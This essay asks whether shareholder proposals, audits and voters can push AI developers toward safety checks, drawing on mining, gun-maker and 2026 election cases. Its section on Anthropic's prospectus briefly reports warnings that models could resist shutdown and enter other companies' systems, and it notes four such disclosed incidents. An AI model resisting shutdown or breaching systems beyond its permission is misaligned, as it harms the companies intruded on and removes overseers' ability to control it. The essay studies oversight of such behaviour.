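A board may make concessions to avoid a shareholder vote. Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Apple Shareholders Stunted*, reports that a conservative group withdrew a proposal about renewable energy after Apple agreed to improve some wording in its disclosures. In Canada, where the rules are similar, the investor group MÉDAC asked 14 companies to sign the government's AI code of conduct. According to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026), shareholders rejected nine of the proposals, but MÉDAC withdrew others after talks with the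 companies.

A shareholder proposal that loses can also put pressure on a board. At most large companies, small investors own too few shares to produce a 25 per cent vote alone, so a result of that size suggests that some big funds voted against management. Those funds also vote on whether to re-elect the directors. Under Rule 14a-8, shareholders can resubmit a proposal that won at least 5 per cent on its first vote, 15 per cent on its second or 25 per cent after that.

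The threat that investors will vote directors out is often weak. At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, 26 per cent of votes backed a proposal for a report on its human rights due diligence, the checks meant to stop customers from using its technology for abuses (Microsoft, 2025). The least popular of its 12 directors still won 91.5 per cent, so at least two thirds of the votes for the report came from investors who did not vote against him.

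Six months after that vote, Microsoft published a summary of its investigation into the Israeli military's use of its cloud. The investors who had sought the report complained that the summary didn't explain the investigation's methods or specific findings. Microsoft had promised to share what it found, so it may well have published something even if the proposal had won no support.

### When insiders hold most of the votes

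Many technology companies have dual-class shares, which give founders or other insiders more votes per share than everyone else. Suppose insiders hold 55 per cent of the votes and oppose the request for a safety audit, while 60 per cent of the remaining votes are in favour. Overall support is then:

0.45 × 60% = 27%

The company can announce that shareholders rejected the audit by nearly three to one, although outside investors supported it by three to two. If every outside investor had voted for it, the proposal would still have lost, with 45 per cent of the vote.

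In June 2026, a Canadian group called SHARE asked the e-commerce company Shopify to pledge to respect human rights and follow international standards in its use of AI. About 13.9 per cent of votes supported the proposal. SHARE estimated that support among independent shareholders was 26.7 per cent. If so, independent shareholders cast about 52 per cent of the votes (13.9 ÷ 26.7) and insiders cast the rest. That is plausible, since BetaKit reports that a special founder's share guarantees Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, 40 per cent of the voting power. SHARE filed the proposal and so had an interest in showing strong independent support, but even its estimate implies that nearly three quarters of the independent vote did not back the proposal.

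At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 60 per cent of the votes, so no proposal can pass without his support. Shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The shareholders had identified a real financial risk, but they couldn't make the company address it.

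### Brumadinho and the world's mining dams

On 25 January 2019, a dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil, releasing mud that killed 270 people. The dam held tailings, the wet waste left after a mine extracts its ore. It belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies, whose shares lost about a quarter of their value on the next trading day.

Investors found they didn't know how many such dams the other companies in their portfolios owned, or which ones might fail. In April, the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds began writing to more than 700 mining and energy companies on behalf of a large group of investors. They gave each company 45 days to publish details of every tailings dam it owned. They asked when an independent expert had last reviewed each dam and whether it had ever failed to be certified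 as stable. They also wanted the chief executive or board chair to sign the answers.

Most of the largest mining companies replied. By early 2020, a public database contained more than 1,700 dams, and companies had admitted to past stability concerns at about one in ten of them. In August 2020, the investors' representatives, the United Nations Environment Programme and the mining industry's main international association published a global safety standard for tailings dams that calls for independent reviews and public disclosure. The association's members, which make up only part of the industry, promised to meet the standard within three years at their most dangerous dams and within five years at the rest.

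The investors had asked for independent checks and a record of past problems, much the same things that campaigners want from AI developers. They got many of the things they asked for in about 18 months without putting a proposal on a ballot. Their task was easier because a company can count its dams, and anyone can find an omitted one on a satellite image. An AI developer could omit an incident with much less risk that an outsider would notice.

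Brumadinho also shows that audits can fail. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD, working for Vale, certified the dam as stable in 2018, months before it collapsed. American regulators later accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, and the company paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. An outside audit of an AI developer could fail in the same way if the auditor depended on the developer for future work.

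### The vote at Sturm Ruger

On 14 February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. In May, shareholders of the gun-maker Sturm Ruger voted on whether the company should report on how it tracked violence involving its guns, what it was doing to make them safer, and what risks gun violence posed to its reputation and finances. A group of religious investors, led by a Catholic hospital system, had proposed the report. The board opposed it, but about 69 per cent of the votes were in favour.

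The religious investors had filed the proposal before the Parkland shooting, as the deadline required, so the shooting didn't prompt it but probably helped it win. Ruger's largest shareholder, BlackRock, voted for it, as did Vanguard. After the shooting, BlackRock had said it would question gun-makers about their business, and its clients were asking whether their savings were invested in guns.

Ruger also has only one class of shares. If insiders had held 55 per cent of the votes and opposed the proposal, 69 per cent support among everyone else would have amounted to 31 per cent overall.

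The company published its report in February 2019, as the proposal requested, but used it to defend its existing approach and saw no need to develop "smart guns" that only their owners can fire. The chief executive had told shareholders that the proposal could make the company write a report but not change its business. The investors obtained disclosure, but there is little sign that it made guns safer.

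### Did investors follow the public or the money?

A disaster can frighten the public and reveal a financial risk on the same day, so the timing of these two cases can't show whether public fear or financial risk moved investors. The mining investors wrote to hundreds of companies that had not been in the news, though they could have directed their demands at Vale if they had mainly been responding to public anger. This suggests they were worried that a similar dam elsewhere could wipe out a quarter of another company's value. But some of them were church funds that also had moral reasons to act, and financial risk alone doesn't explain why there was no worldwide demand for disclosure after 2015, when another dam part-owned by Vale collapsed and killed 19 people.

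Public anger was part of the financial risk at Ruger. Retailers had begun to restrict gun sales, and a gun-maker could expect more lawsuits and stricter laws. BlackRock could vote for the report on financial grounds without taking a view on gun control, but the financial case would have been weaker if the public had ignored the shooting.

The cases suggest that investors don't need a mobilised public to act if they can see how a danger could cost them money. When the harm falls on strangers, as it does with guns, the public may have to make that harm expensive for investors before large funds will act. Two well-known successes can't show how often investors fail after a disaster, and neither case involved a company whose founders controlled the shareholder vote.

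### What shareholders have asked AI companies for

Shareholders have voted on AI at several large companies, but mostly not on the dangers that the frontier AI laws address.

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Apple, 2025 | A report on the risks of obtaining AI data unethically | 11.6% |
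| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on how it oversees the use of data in AI | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on whether its human rights checks work | 26.3% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on the risk of censorship by generative AI | 0.7% |
| Shopify, 2026 | A pledge to respect human rights when using AI | 13.9% |
| Palantir | A human rights impact assessment | 56% of non-insiders |

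*Percentages are of votes for and against, without abstentions. The Apple and Microsoft results come from the companies' own counts, Shopify's from press coverage and Palantir's from investors who backed the proposal.*

At Apple's 2024 meeting, shareholders cast 3.33 billion votes for the AI report and 5.55 billion against, with 251 million abstentions. Support was 37.5 per cent, or 36.5 per cent if abstentions are included. Both figures exclude nearly 3.3 billion shares whose owners had not told their brokers how to vote.

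Shareholder support for AI proposals at Apple fell by more than two thirds in a year, but the two proposals were different. The first asked for a transparency report, according to PRI's *Report on the use of AI at APPLE INC*, an entry in an investor network's database of votes. An investor could support that without accusing the company of anything. The second, recorded in Apple's *Form 8-K* (2025), assumed that the company's use of data might be unethical. The fall is therefore weak evidence that investors lost interest in AI.

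Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) quotes a nun whose religious order filed the Palantir proposal as saying that 56 per cent of the company's non-insider investors supported it. Palantir's founders can control just under half of the votes. If they cast them all against the proposal, 56 per cent support among the rest would be about 28 per cent overall.

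None of these proposals included an independent audit of a model's safety or disclosure of incidents in which a company lost control of a model. In 2025 Microsoft's shareholders voted on a proposal for an "audit" of the risk that a European security programme would lead to censorship, and it won 0.8 per cent of the vote. The proposal on human rights checks comes closest to a safety audit because it covers whether the company can detect customers who misuse its AI and cloud services, but it doesn't cover whether a model might escape from a test or help someone make a weapon.

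Until 2026, several leading frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were private companies, so members of the public could not buy shares and file shareholder proposals. Shareholders could have asked Microsoft, Meta or Google's parent, Alphabet, for safety audits, but the investors who filed proposals at Microsoft and Apple were mostly concerned with other issues, such as human rights, privacy and free speech. A campaign for safety audits would need to recruit some of these experienced filers or find new ones.

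The Microsoft votes suggest that public attention can help. The two most popular proposals, the one on human rights checks and another on data centres in countries with poor human rights records, each won more than a quarter of the votes. GeekWire notes that they followed a summer of criticism and protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. The other four proposals had no comparable controversy, and none won more than 13.4 per cent. But they also covered different subjects, and large funds may prefer proposals about human rights to proposals about censorship.

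Microsoft scheduled another vote on its human rights checks for 8 December 2026. This time the lead filer and 55 other shareholders together held more than $300 million of shares, compared with $80 million a year earlier. That is still a tiny fraction of the company, so if support rises well above 26 per cent, large funds will have changed their votes.

### The SEC steps back

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed with its reasons. If the staff agreed, they said they would not recommend action against the company. On 17 November 2025, the staff announced that they would stop answering nearly all such requests for the 2026 annual meeting season. They cited a shortage of resources after a government shutdown and said companies already had plenty of guidance.

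Companies still had to notify the SEC and the shareholder before excluding a proposal, but the SEC would not judge whether the reason was good. A shareholder who disagreed could sue, which costs far more than writing a letter. According to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down 17 per cent from 951 a year earlier. About 7 per cent of the proposals that reached a vote won a majority, compared with 14 per cent in 2025.

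There are possible causes other than the SEC's withdrawal. EIN Presswire found no sign that companies excluded proposals at a much higher rate, and fear of lawsuits was part of the reason they held back. Other changes may have discouraged large funds. In February 2025, SEC staff suggested that a fund that presses a company's managers too hard might have to file the more demanding disclosures required of investors who seek influence over it. In December, President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers, the firms that recommend to funds how they should vote.

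The number of shareholder proposals put to a vote at Apple fell from five in 2024 to four in 2025 and one in 2026, which concerned China. Tulipshare, a British group, had filed a proposal about how AI and data centres might affect the company's energy strategy. Apple argued that the proposal amounted to micromanagement, and Tulipshare withdrew it.

The SEC went much further in September 2026, when it proposed in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* to abolish the rule and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. Texas already lets its listed companies require a proponent to hold $1 million of shares or 3 per cent of the company. Few religious orders or individual campaigners could meet that threshold at a large developer.

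Under the plan, a shareholder might still be able to raise a proposal at the meeting. But most shareholders vote in advance by authorising the company to cast their votes, and the SEC also wants to give companies more freedom to use those votes against a proposal that was not in the proxy statement. Shareholders could opt out for their own shares, but those who did nothing would in effect leave the decision to management.

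The SEC argues that Congress never gave it the authority to make the rule. Its commissioners also object to the cost. One of them, Hester Peirce, has said the SEC should protect investors from having company resources spent on proposals that don't aim to increase the company's value. This objection has some merit, because companies have to answer every proposal, including some that win less than 1 per cent of the vote. But resubmission thresholds already remove many unpopular proposals without blocking popular ones.

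The plan is still a proposal, and the SEC gave the public 60 days to comment. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Microsoft has agreed to keep the current eligibility thresholds for a year whatever the SEC does. The company made the agreement with Paul Chesser, a conservative activist who hopes other companies will follow. Campaigners for AI audits also need access to the shareholder ballot, though they want very different things from companies than conservative activists do.

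### What Anthropic had to disclose

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest initial public offering on record. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion.

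A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's included 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could resist being shut down. It also said insurers might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that the company also warned it may discover a model's new capabilities only after releasing it, which could lead to safety incidents.

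Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to mention every serious danger it could think of, but much less to describe how often each one had occurred. A warning that models "could" enter other companies' systems protects Anthropic in court, but investors learn little from it about how many times Anthropic's models have done so. Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents before the listing, so the prospectus added little transparency on this point.

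Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic's prospectus was. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling its models as a mostly routine problem and played down the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the prospectus included little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

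Public companies must file annual and quarterly reports and promptly disclose major events. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, proposed adding AI incidents to the events that require a prompt filing, as the SEC did with cyberattacks in 2023. Their list includes major failures and significant changes to a model's safeguards. If the SEC adopted this, investors and the public would learn about an incident at the same time. They would also know which company was responsible, which California's annual digest won't show.

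Securities law requires disclosure only of what is "material", meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. An intrusion into three small companies' systems might not qualify at a developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.01 per cent of that revenue, so a fine would not make a breach material either. Strauss and O'Reilly accept this limit deliberately, because they think the risks that matter come from commercial competition and not from runaway models. Someone worried about runaway models would need a rule that also covers incidents that are not material to investors.

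### Shareholders who can't outvote the founders

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders. The seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including shareholder proposals. They decide by majority how to vote it, so four people can control the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If 60 per cent of the remaining votes supported a safety audit and the special share was voted against it, overall support would be 29.9 per cent. The founders also hold some of those remaining votes through about 1.7 billion ordinary shares.

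A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic intends them to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. They could elect directors who want an outside audit, and the board already has a safety and risk committee. But thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

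This structure also protects the company from investors who want it to move faster. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes the fear that analysts will punish Anthropic for being "slow and too safe" if OpenAI releases a more powerful product first. Shareholders who think Anthropic is too slow can sell their shares, but they can't replace the board. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to "business or political pressure". Anthropic also told investors that it might give up profitable opportunities because of its public purpose.

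Outsiders who trust the founders may be glad of this arrangement, but those who don't have lost a way to check on them, because the votes that can defeat a demand for speed can also defeat a demand for an audit. A company could let its founders keep control of strategy while promising to publish any safety report that most outside shareholders requested. Anthropic has made no such promise, but before it had public shareholders, it gave six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have.

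### Auditing safety like accounts

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, would make audits compulsory. Her Korea Times article, *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, uses the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a model. Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting fraud at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. It requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep the accounts accurate. At many public companies, an independent auditor must then verify the assessment.

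Zhang proposes similar rules for a developer's most important safety controls. Outside auditors would regularly assess these controls, and regulators would examine any serious weakness in how managers ran them. She points to Anthropic's incidents, which came partly from miscommunication with its testing partner and badly configured test environments. An auditor wouldn't need to fully understand a model to notice that nobody had checked whether a test was connected to the internet.

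Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but Zhang's version would apply nationally and give investors the results in a form they already use. It could also be harder for managers to ignore, because under Sarbanes-Oxley chief executives personally certify their companies' financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

Financial auditors can rely on detailed standards developed over decades, whereas experts still disagree about what counts as a sufficient safety test for an AI model. An early AI auditor might therefore check that a company had followed its own procedures without being able to say whether they were any good. Sarbanes-Oxley audits were also imposed by Congress rather than won by shareholder vote, and only after two scandals had cost investors and employees a great deal of money. Zhang thinks public pressure over AI safety has so far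 been too weak to force change, and hopes that ordinary people will care more once their pensions depend on AI companies.

### Investors who profit from speed

The finance researcher Marta Khomyn doubts that investors will enforce AI safety. She argues that disclosure works when investors can price a risk and choose to avoid it, and that they can do neither with an AI catastrophe. Insurers may be unable to cover the liability, and anyone whose pension is invested in the whole stock market already owns shares in AI companies. She regards safety as a public good. A developer keeps the profit from moving quickly but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong, so she concludes that governments will have to require independent testing.

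Suppose a safety test would delay a new model and cost the developer $1 billion in profit. The test would lower the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion by 0.02 percentage points. The expected benefit to the world is $2 billion, so the test is worth doing. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. If that is $2 trillion, their expected benefit is only $400 million, and they would rather skip the test. Publishing these figures would not change their minds, because they would still expect to make more money by skipping it.

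A large pension fund might calculate differently. Suppose the catastrophe would also take $5 trillion off the value of other listed companies, and the fund owns 1 per cent of each of them and of the developer. The delay would cost the fund $10 million. The test would save it an expected $14 million, since it would otherwise risk losing 1 per cent of $7 trillion. So the fund should vote for the test, even though an investor who held shares only in the developer would vote against it. The mining investors were in a similar position, because they held shares in many companies whose dams might fail.

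This makes Khomyn's point about pensions more hopeful, since an investor who can't avoid a risk has a reason to reduce it. But a fund would need an estimate of the probability, and the 0.02 percentage points in the example are invented. Fund managers also compete on short-term returns and may not get much credit for preventing a catastrophe. Reuters reports that major fund firms have been giving less support to many shareholder resolutions. At a developer like Anthropic, a fund that wanted the test would also have to persuade at least four of the founders.

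## How constituents' concern reaches lawmakers and enforcers

Voters can replace some of the officials who regulate Anthropic. Forty-three American states, including California, New York and Illinois, elect their attorney general, so a voter who thinks the office ignored a breach can vote against the person responsible. Otherwise, her concern has to go through legislators. California's legislators can't sue a developer under SB 53, but they can vote to fund engineers in the Attorney General's office or to make the Office of Emergency Services pass on its incident reports. They can also question both offices at public hearings. Members of Congress have similar powers over federal agencies, and they decide whether a federal law will pre-empt the state ones.

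A legislator may do none of this if he doesn't know what his constituents think, or if he expects them to vote based on other issues.

### What politicians know about their voters

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested whether legislators vote differently when they have good information about their constituents' opinions. In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met for a special session on the governor's spending proposals. The researchers surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

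The legislators who received the survey results were randomly chosen, so party or district is unlikely to explain why they voted differently from the rest. Those who didn't receive the results apparently didn't know what their constituents wanted, or weren't sure enough to act on it. The constituents had only answered a survey, so their opinion changed votes without any mobilisation. But somebody had to pay for the survey and deliver the results, and legislators seldom get such precise information before a vote.

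Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew his finding that legislators had passed the results on to like-minded colleagues and that this nearly doubled the total effect. A coding error had made all the legislators look equally close to one another in ideology. The correction does not affect Butler and Nickerson's result.

Without such surveys, politicians can be badly wrong about what their voters think. In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron surveyed 1,803 candidates for state legislatures, more than a third of whom already held office (*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, 2017). They asked the candidates "what percent of the people living in your district would agree" with various policies, and compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 members of the public.

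| Policy | Support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Letting police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

On all seven policies in the 2014 analysis, politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were. Their estimates rose and fell with real opinion from one district to the next, but were too conservative in almost every district.

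Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians judge public opinion partly by who contacts them. In 2008, Republicans were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives to express an opinion. They were also especially likely to contact Republican politicians, who made larger errors in judging opinion than Democratic politicians did.

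The letters a legislator receives can mislead her about what her constituents think. Suppose 8,400 people in her district support background checks and 1,600 oppose them. If one supporter in 100 and one opponent in 20 write to her, she gets 84 letters in favour and 80 against, and concludes that the district is evenly divided.

This explanation rests on a correlation, and polls can mislead. In 2016, voters in Maine rejected a measure to extend background checks to private gun sales, and voters in Nevada approved one by less than a percentage point. The politicians' estimates of their constituents' views didn't match the polls, but they may have been closer to how people vote after a hard campaign.

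The study did not cover AI, and politicians could misjudge opinion on AI in either direction. But a legislator who relies on the people who contact her will hear a great deal from developers' paid lobbyists. Constituents may not need large numbers to compete with them. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls changed how legislators voted. If the same is true of AI, a small group of callers could change votes in a state legislature, provided that lawmakers believe the calls are genuine. Leicht doubts that a funded movement can meet that condition.

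### Wide support and low priority

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, according to an October survey cited in Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). But very few say it decides their vote, according to several polls from the same autumn collected by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that is wary of AI regulation. The NBC exit poll in the table comes from International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. For Britain, *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Parker works.

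| People surveyed | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American registered voters, October 2026 | Do they want more AI regulation? | 66% did |
| American voters, New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | Which issue matters most in deciding their vote for Congress? | Under 1% chose AI and data centres |
| American voters, Gallup, autumn 2026 | How do 11 issues rank? | AI and data centres came 10th, ahead of climate change |
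| American voters, NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much did AI and data centres affect their vote for Congress? | 56% called them a "crucial or major factor" |
| 1,928 British adults, late 2025 | Do they agree that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe", even if that slows things down? | 89% agreed |

*Words in quotation marks are from the survey or from reports of it. The other questions are paraphrases.*

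The 56 per cent and the "under 1 per cent" are compatible because they come from different questions. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues major factors. She might say that prices, corruption and data centres were all major factors and still have chosen her candidate because of prices. AI did badly on the ranking questions, which are closer to what salience means.

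If fewer than one voter in 100 ranks AI as the most important issue, an attorney general deciding whether to sue an AI developer is unlikely to lose office over AI alone. She has more to fear in a close race, where an opponent can add her inaction to a list of other complaints.

Parker reports strong support in Britain for the powers that enforcement requires. In the late 2025 survey, 82 per cent backed mandatory safety testing, and 85 per cent wanted government or regulators to be able to remove harmful AI tools from public use. Only 38 per cent thought it important to keep up with other countries "even if this means lighter rules". These figures probably overstate the strength of feeling, since people tend to agree with pollsters' statements, and agreeing commits them to nothing. Parker also doesn't say how AI ranks against issues such as the health service or the cost of living.

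Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months after winning, it had not proposed a bill, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. Public support was not enough to produce a law, let alone get one enforced.

### The 99–1 vote

In the early summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to ban states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the ban failed even though Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the White House.

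The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed and he no longer had the votes to keep it. By then, the ban's supporters had little reason to go on record defending it.

The senators had also heard from people with more influence than the average constituent. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to drop the ban, as had 17 Republican governors. The attorneys general would have lost some of their powers under the ban, so they had reason to object whether or not voters cared. Campaigners and parents' groups also opposed it, and senators may have worried about how a vote to protect technology companies would look. But with public interest in AI so low, it is hard to credit the result mainly to voters.

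Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the vote, and a ban would have made the law very hard to enforce. Supporters of pre-emption tried again with the annual defence bill and, according to Jones Walker, gave up after opposition from both parties. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group in Washington, complains that opponents now label pre-emption proposals "a gift to big tech" before anyone has discussed what they would do.

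### Two networks and one primary

AI companies and their investors tried to make politicians more cautious about regulation by spending on elections. American law lets super PACs raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter relaying The Intercept's analysis of federal election filings, reports that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, in which the parties choose their candidates.

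One of them, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million between them. The network says it wants a single national framework for AI. Reporters at NOTUS, a political news site, describe that phrase as a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

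The other network, Public First, supports transparency rules for frontier developers and opposes pre-emption. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's $20 million went to the network's nonprofit arm. According to The Intercept, the donation was made on the condition that the network did not use it for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

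More than two fifths of the networks' spending on primaries went to one contest in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future had named him as its first target. It spent about $8.2 million opposing him, while Public First spent about $13.2 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, with 35 per cent to Lasher's 39.1 per cent when 85 per cent of the vote had been counted.

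Bores's law drew $8.2 million of opposition, which could alarm a legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI law. But the same fight brought Bores even more support, and he said afterwards that the industry's spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The vote is weak evidence of what people in Manhattan thought of AI rules. The retiring congressman and former mayor Michael Bloomberg both supported Lasher, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him. Governor Hochul, who had signed the RAISE Act, also endorsed him, which suggests that his supporters were not voting against the act.

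Both networks spent much less after the primaries. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, while Public First had spent $1.1 million. Most of the spending went to races that were not close. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) lists pro-AI groups among the losers, and International Business Times says Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. International Business Times also says groups focused on AI safety did well, but it is easy to build a good record by backing candidates in safe seats. The results are stronger evidence that the industry's money failed to frighten politicians this time than that its opponents' money won votes.

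### The November election and the data centres

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the election on 3 November 2026. They had at least 259 of the 435 House seats by 25 November, with three races still open, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) gives them 56 of the 100 Senate seats, up from 47. Voters were angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran, so Democrats would probably have made large gains even if nobody had mentioned AI.

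Candidates did campaign on one AI issue, the data centres that house the computers used to train and run models. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had once promised to make the state the centre of AI development. In August he stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid, but his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the freeze a pause "in name only" and beat him.

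Some places also voted on data centres directly, and voters approved 40 of 41 measures to limit them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that the successful measures varied a great deal. Some imposed a ban or a temporary halt, while others only changed zoning or required local approval. None of the measures, as described, involves inspecting an AI model or penalising a developer for skipping a test.

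The exit poll has a similar problem because its question joined AI with data centres. A farmer worried about his well and a programmer worried about rogue agents could both have called the issue "crucial". Journalists also disagreed about what the answers meant. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes the question as being about data centres alone. It reports the same 56 per cent total, with 23 per cent of voters calling the issue crucial and 33 per cent a major factor. The figure can't measure how many voters want officials to enforce AI safety rules.

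People's own explanations suggest that many had other things in mind. In August, the researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 American adults about data centres, and 65 per cent opposed having one built in their community. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity or water. Thirteen per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and the AI industry.

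Concern about data centres overlaps with concern about AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters opposed a local data centre. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, told Broadband Breakfast that data centres are "the physical manifestation of the technology", which gives people somewhere to direct a wider fear. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future, including those about inequality and the power of technology billionaires.

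Data centres may have changed fewer votes than the headlines suggest. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed having one nearby, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates. The researchers in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, after accounting for party and ideology. That could mean the issue moved voters towards the Democrats, or that people who had already turned against the Republicans adopted the Democrats' view of data centres.

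An election's effect on politicians may depend less on why people voted than on how politicians explain the vote. Before the election, Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the federal communications regulator, predicted that if Abbott lost and the Democrat Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race, "everybody else in the political business" would conclude that the revolt against AI was real. Abbott lost and Brown won. The day after the election, the Republican senator Josh Hawley backed a nationwide halt to data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*.

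This signal could help safety enforcement or distract from it. An attorney general who concludes that voters dislike AI companies may feel freer to sue one. But a legislator can satisfy the same voters by restricting data centres, which they can see, while leaving the inspection of models unfunded.

### How far this came from below

Voting for a limit on data centres is a form of public mobilisation, and there is good evidence that the opposition to data centres began with the public. Democrats united around the issue only about a year before the election, and prominent Republicans changed their position when the opposition grew. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres. Neither party had an obvious interest in starting a dispute that would divide its supporters from its donors.

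Campaigns and outside groups then amplified the concern, spending $173 million on advertising about data centres during the general election, nearly all of it negative. That is about 20 times what the two AI networks had spent directly on general-election races by late October. Some voters who called data centres a major factor in November may have been repeating what they had seen in television advertisements in October.

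Anthropic gave money to Public First, which campaigns for rules like those in SB 53. It had no obvious reason to fund the revolt against data centres, which it needs as much as its rivals do. The popular movement was mostly about land, water and electricity bills, while one of the AI developers was among the largest funders of the campaign for safety rules. Anthropic may sincerely want those rules, but it could also benefit if they cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic.

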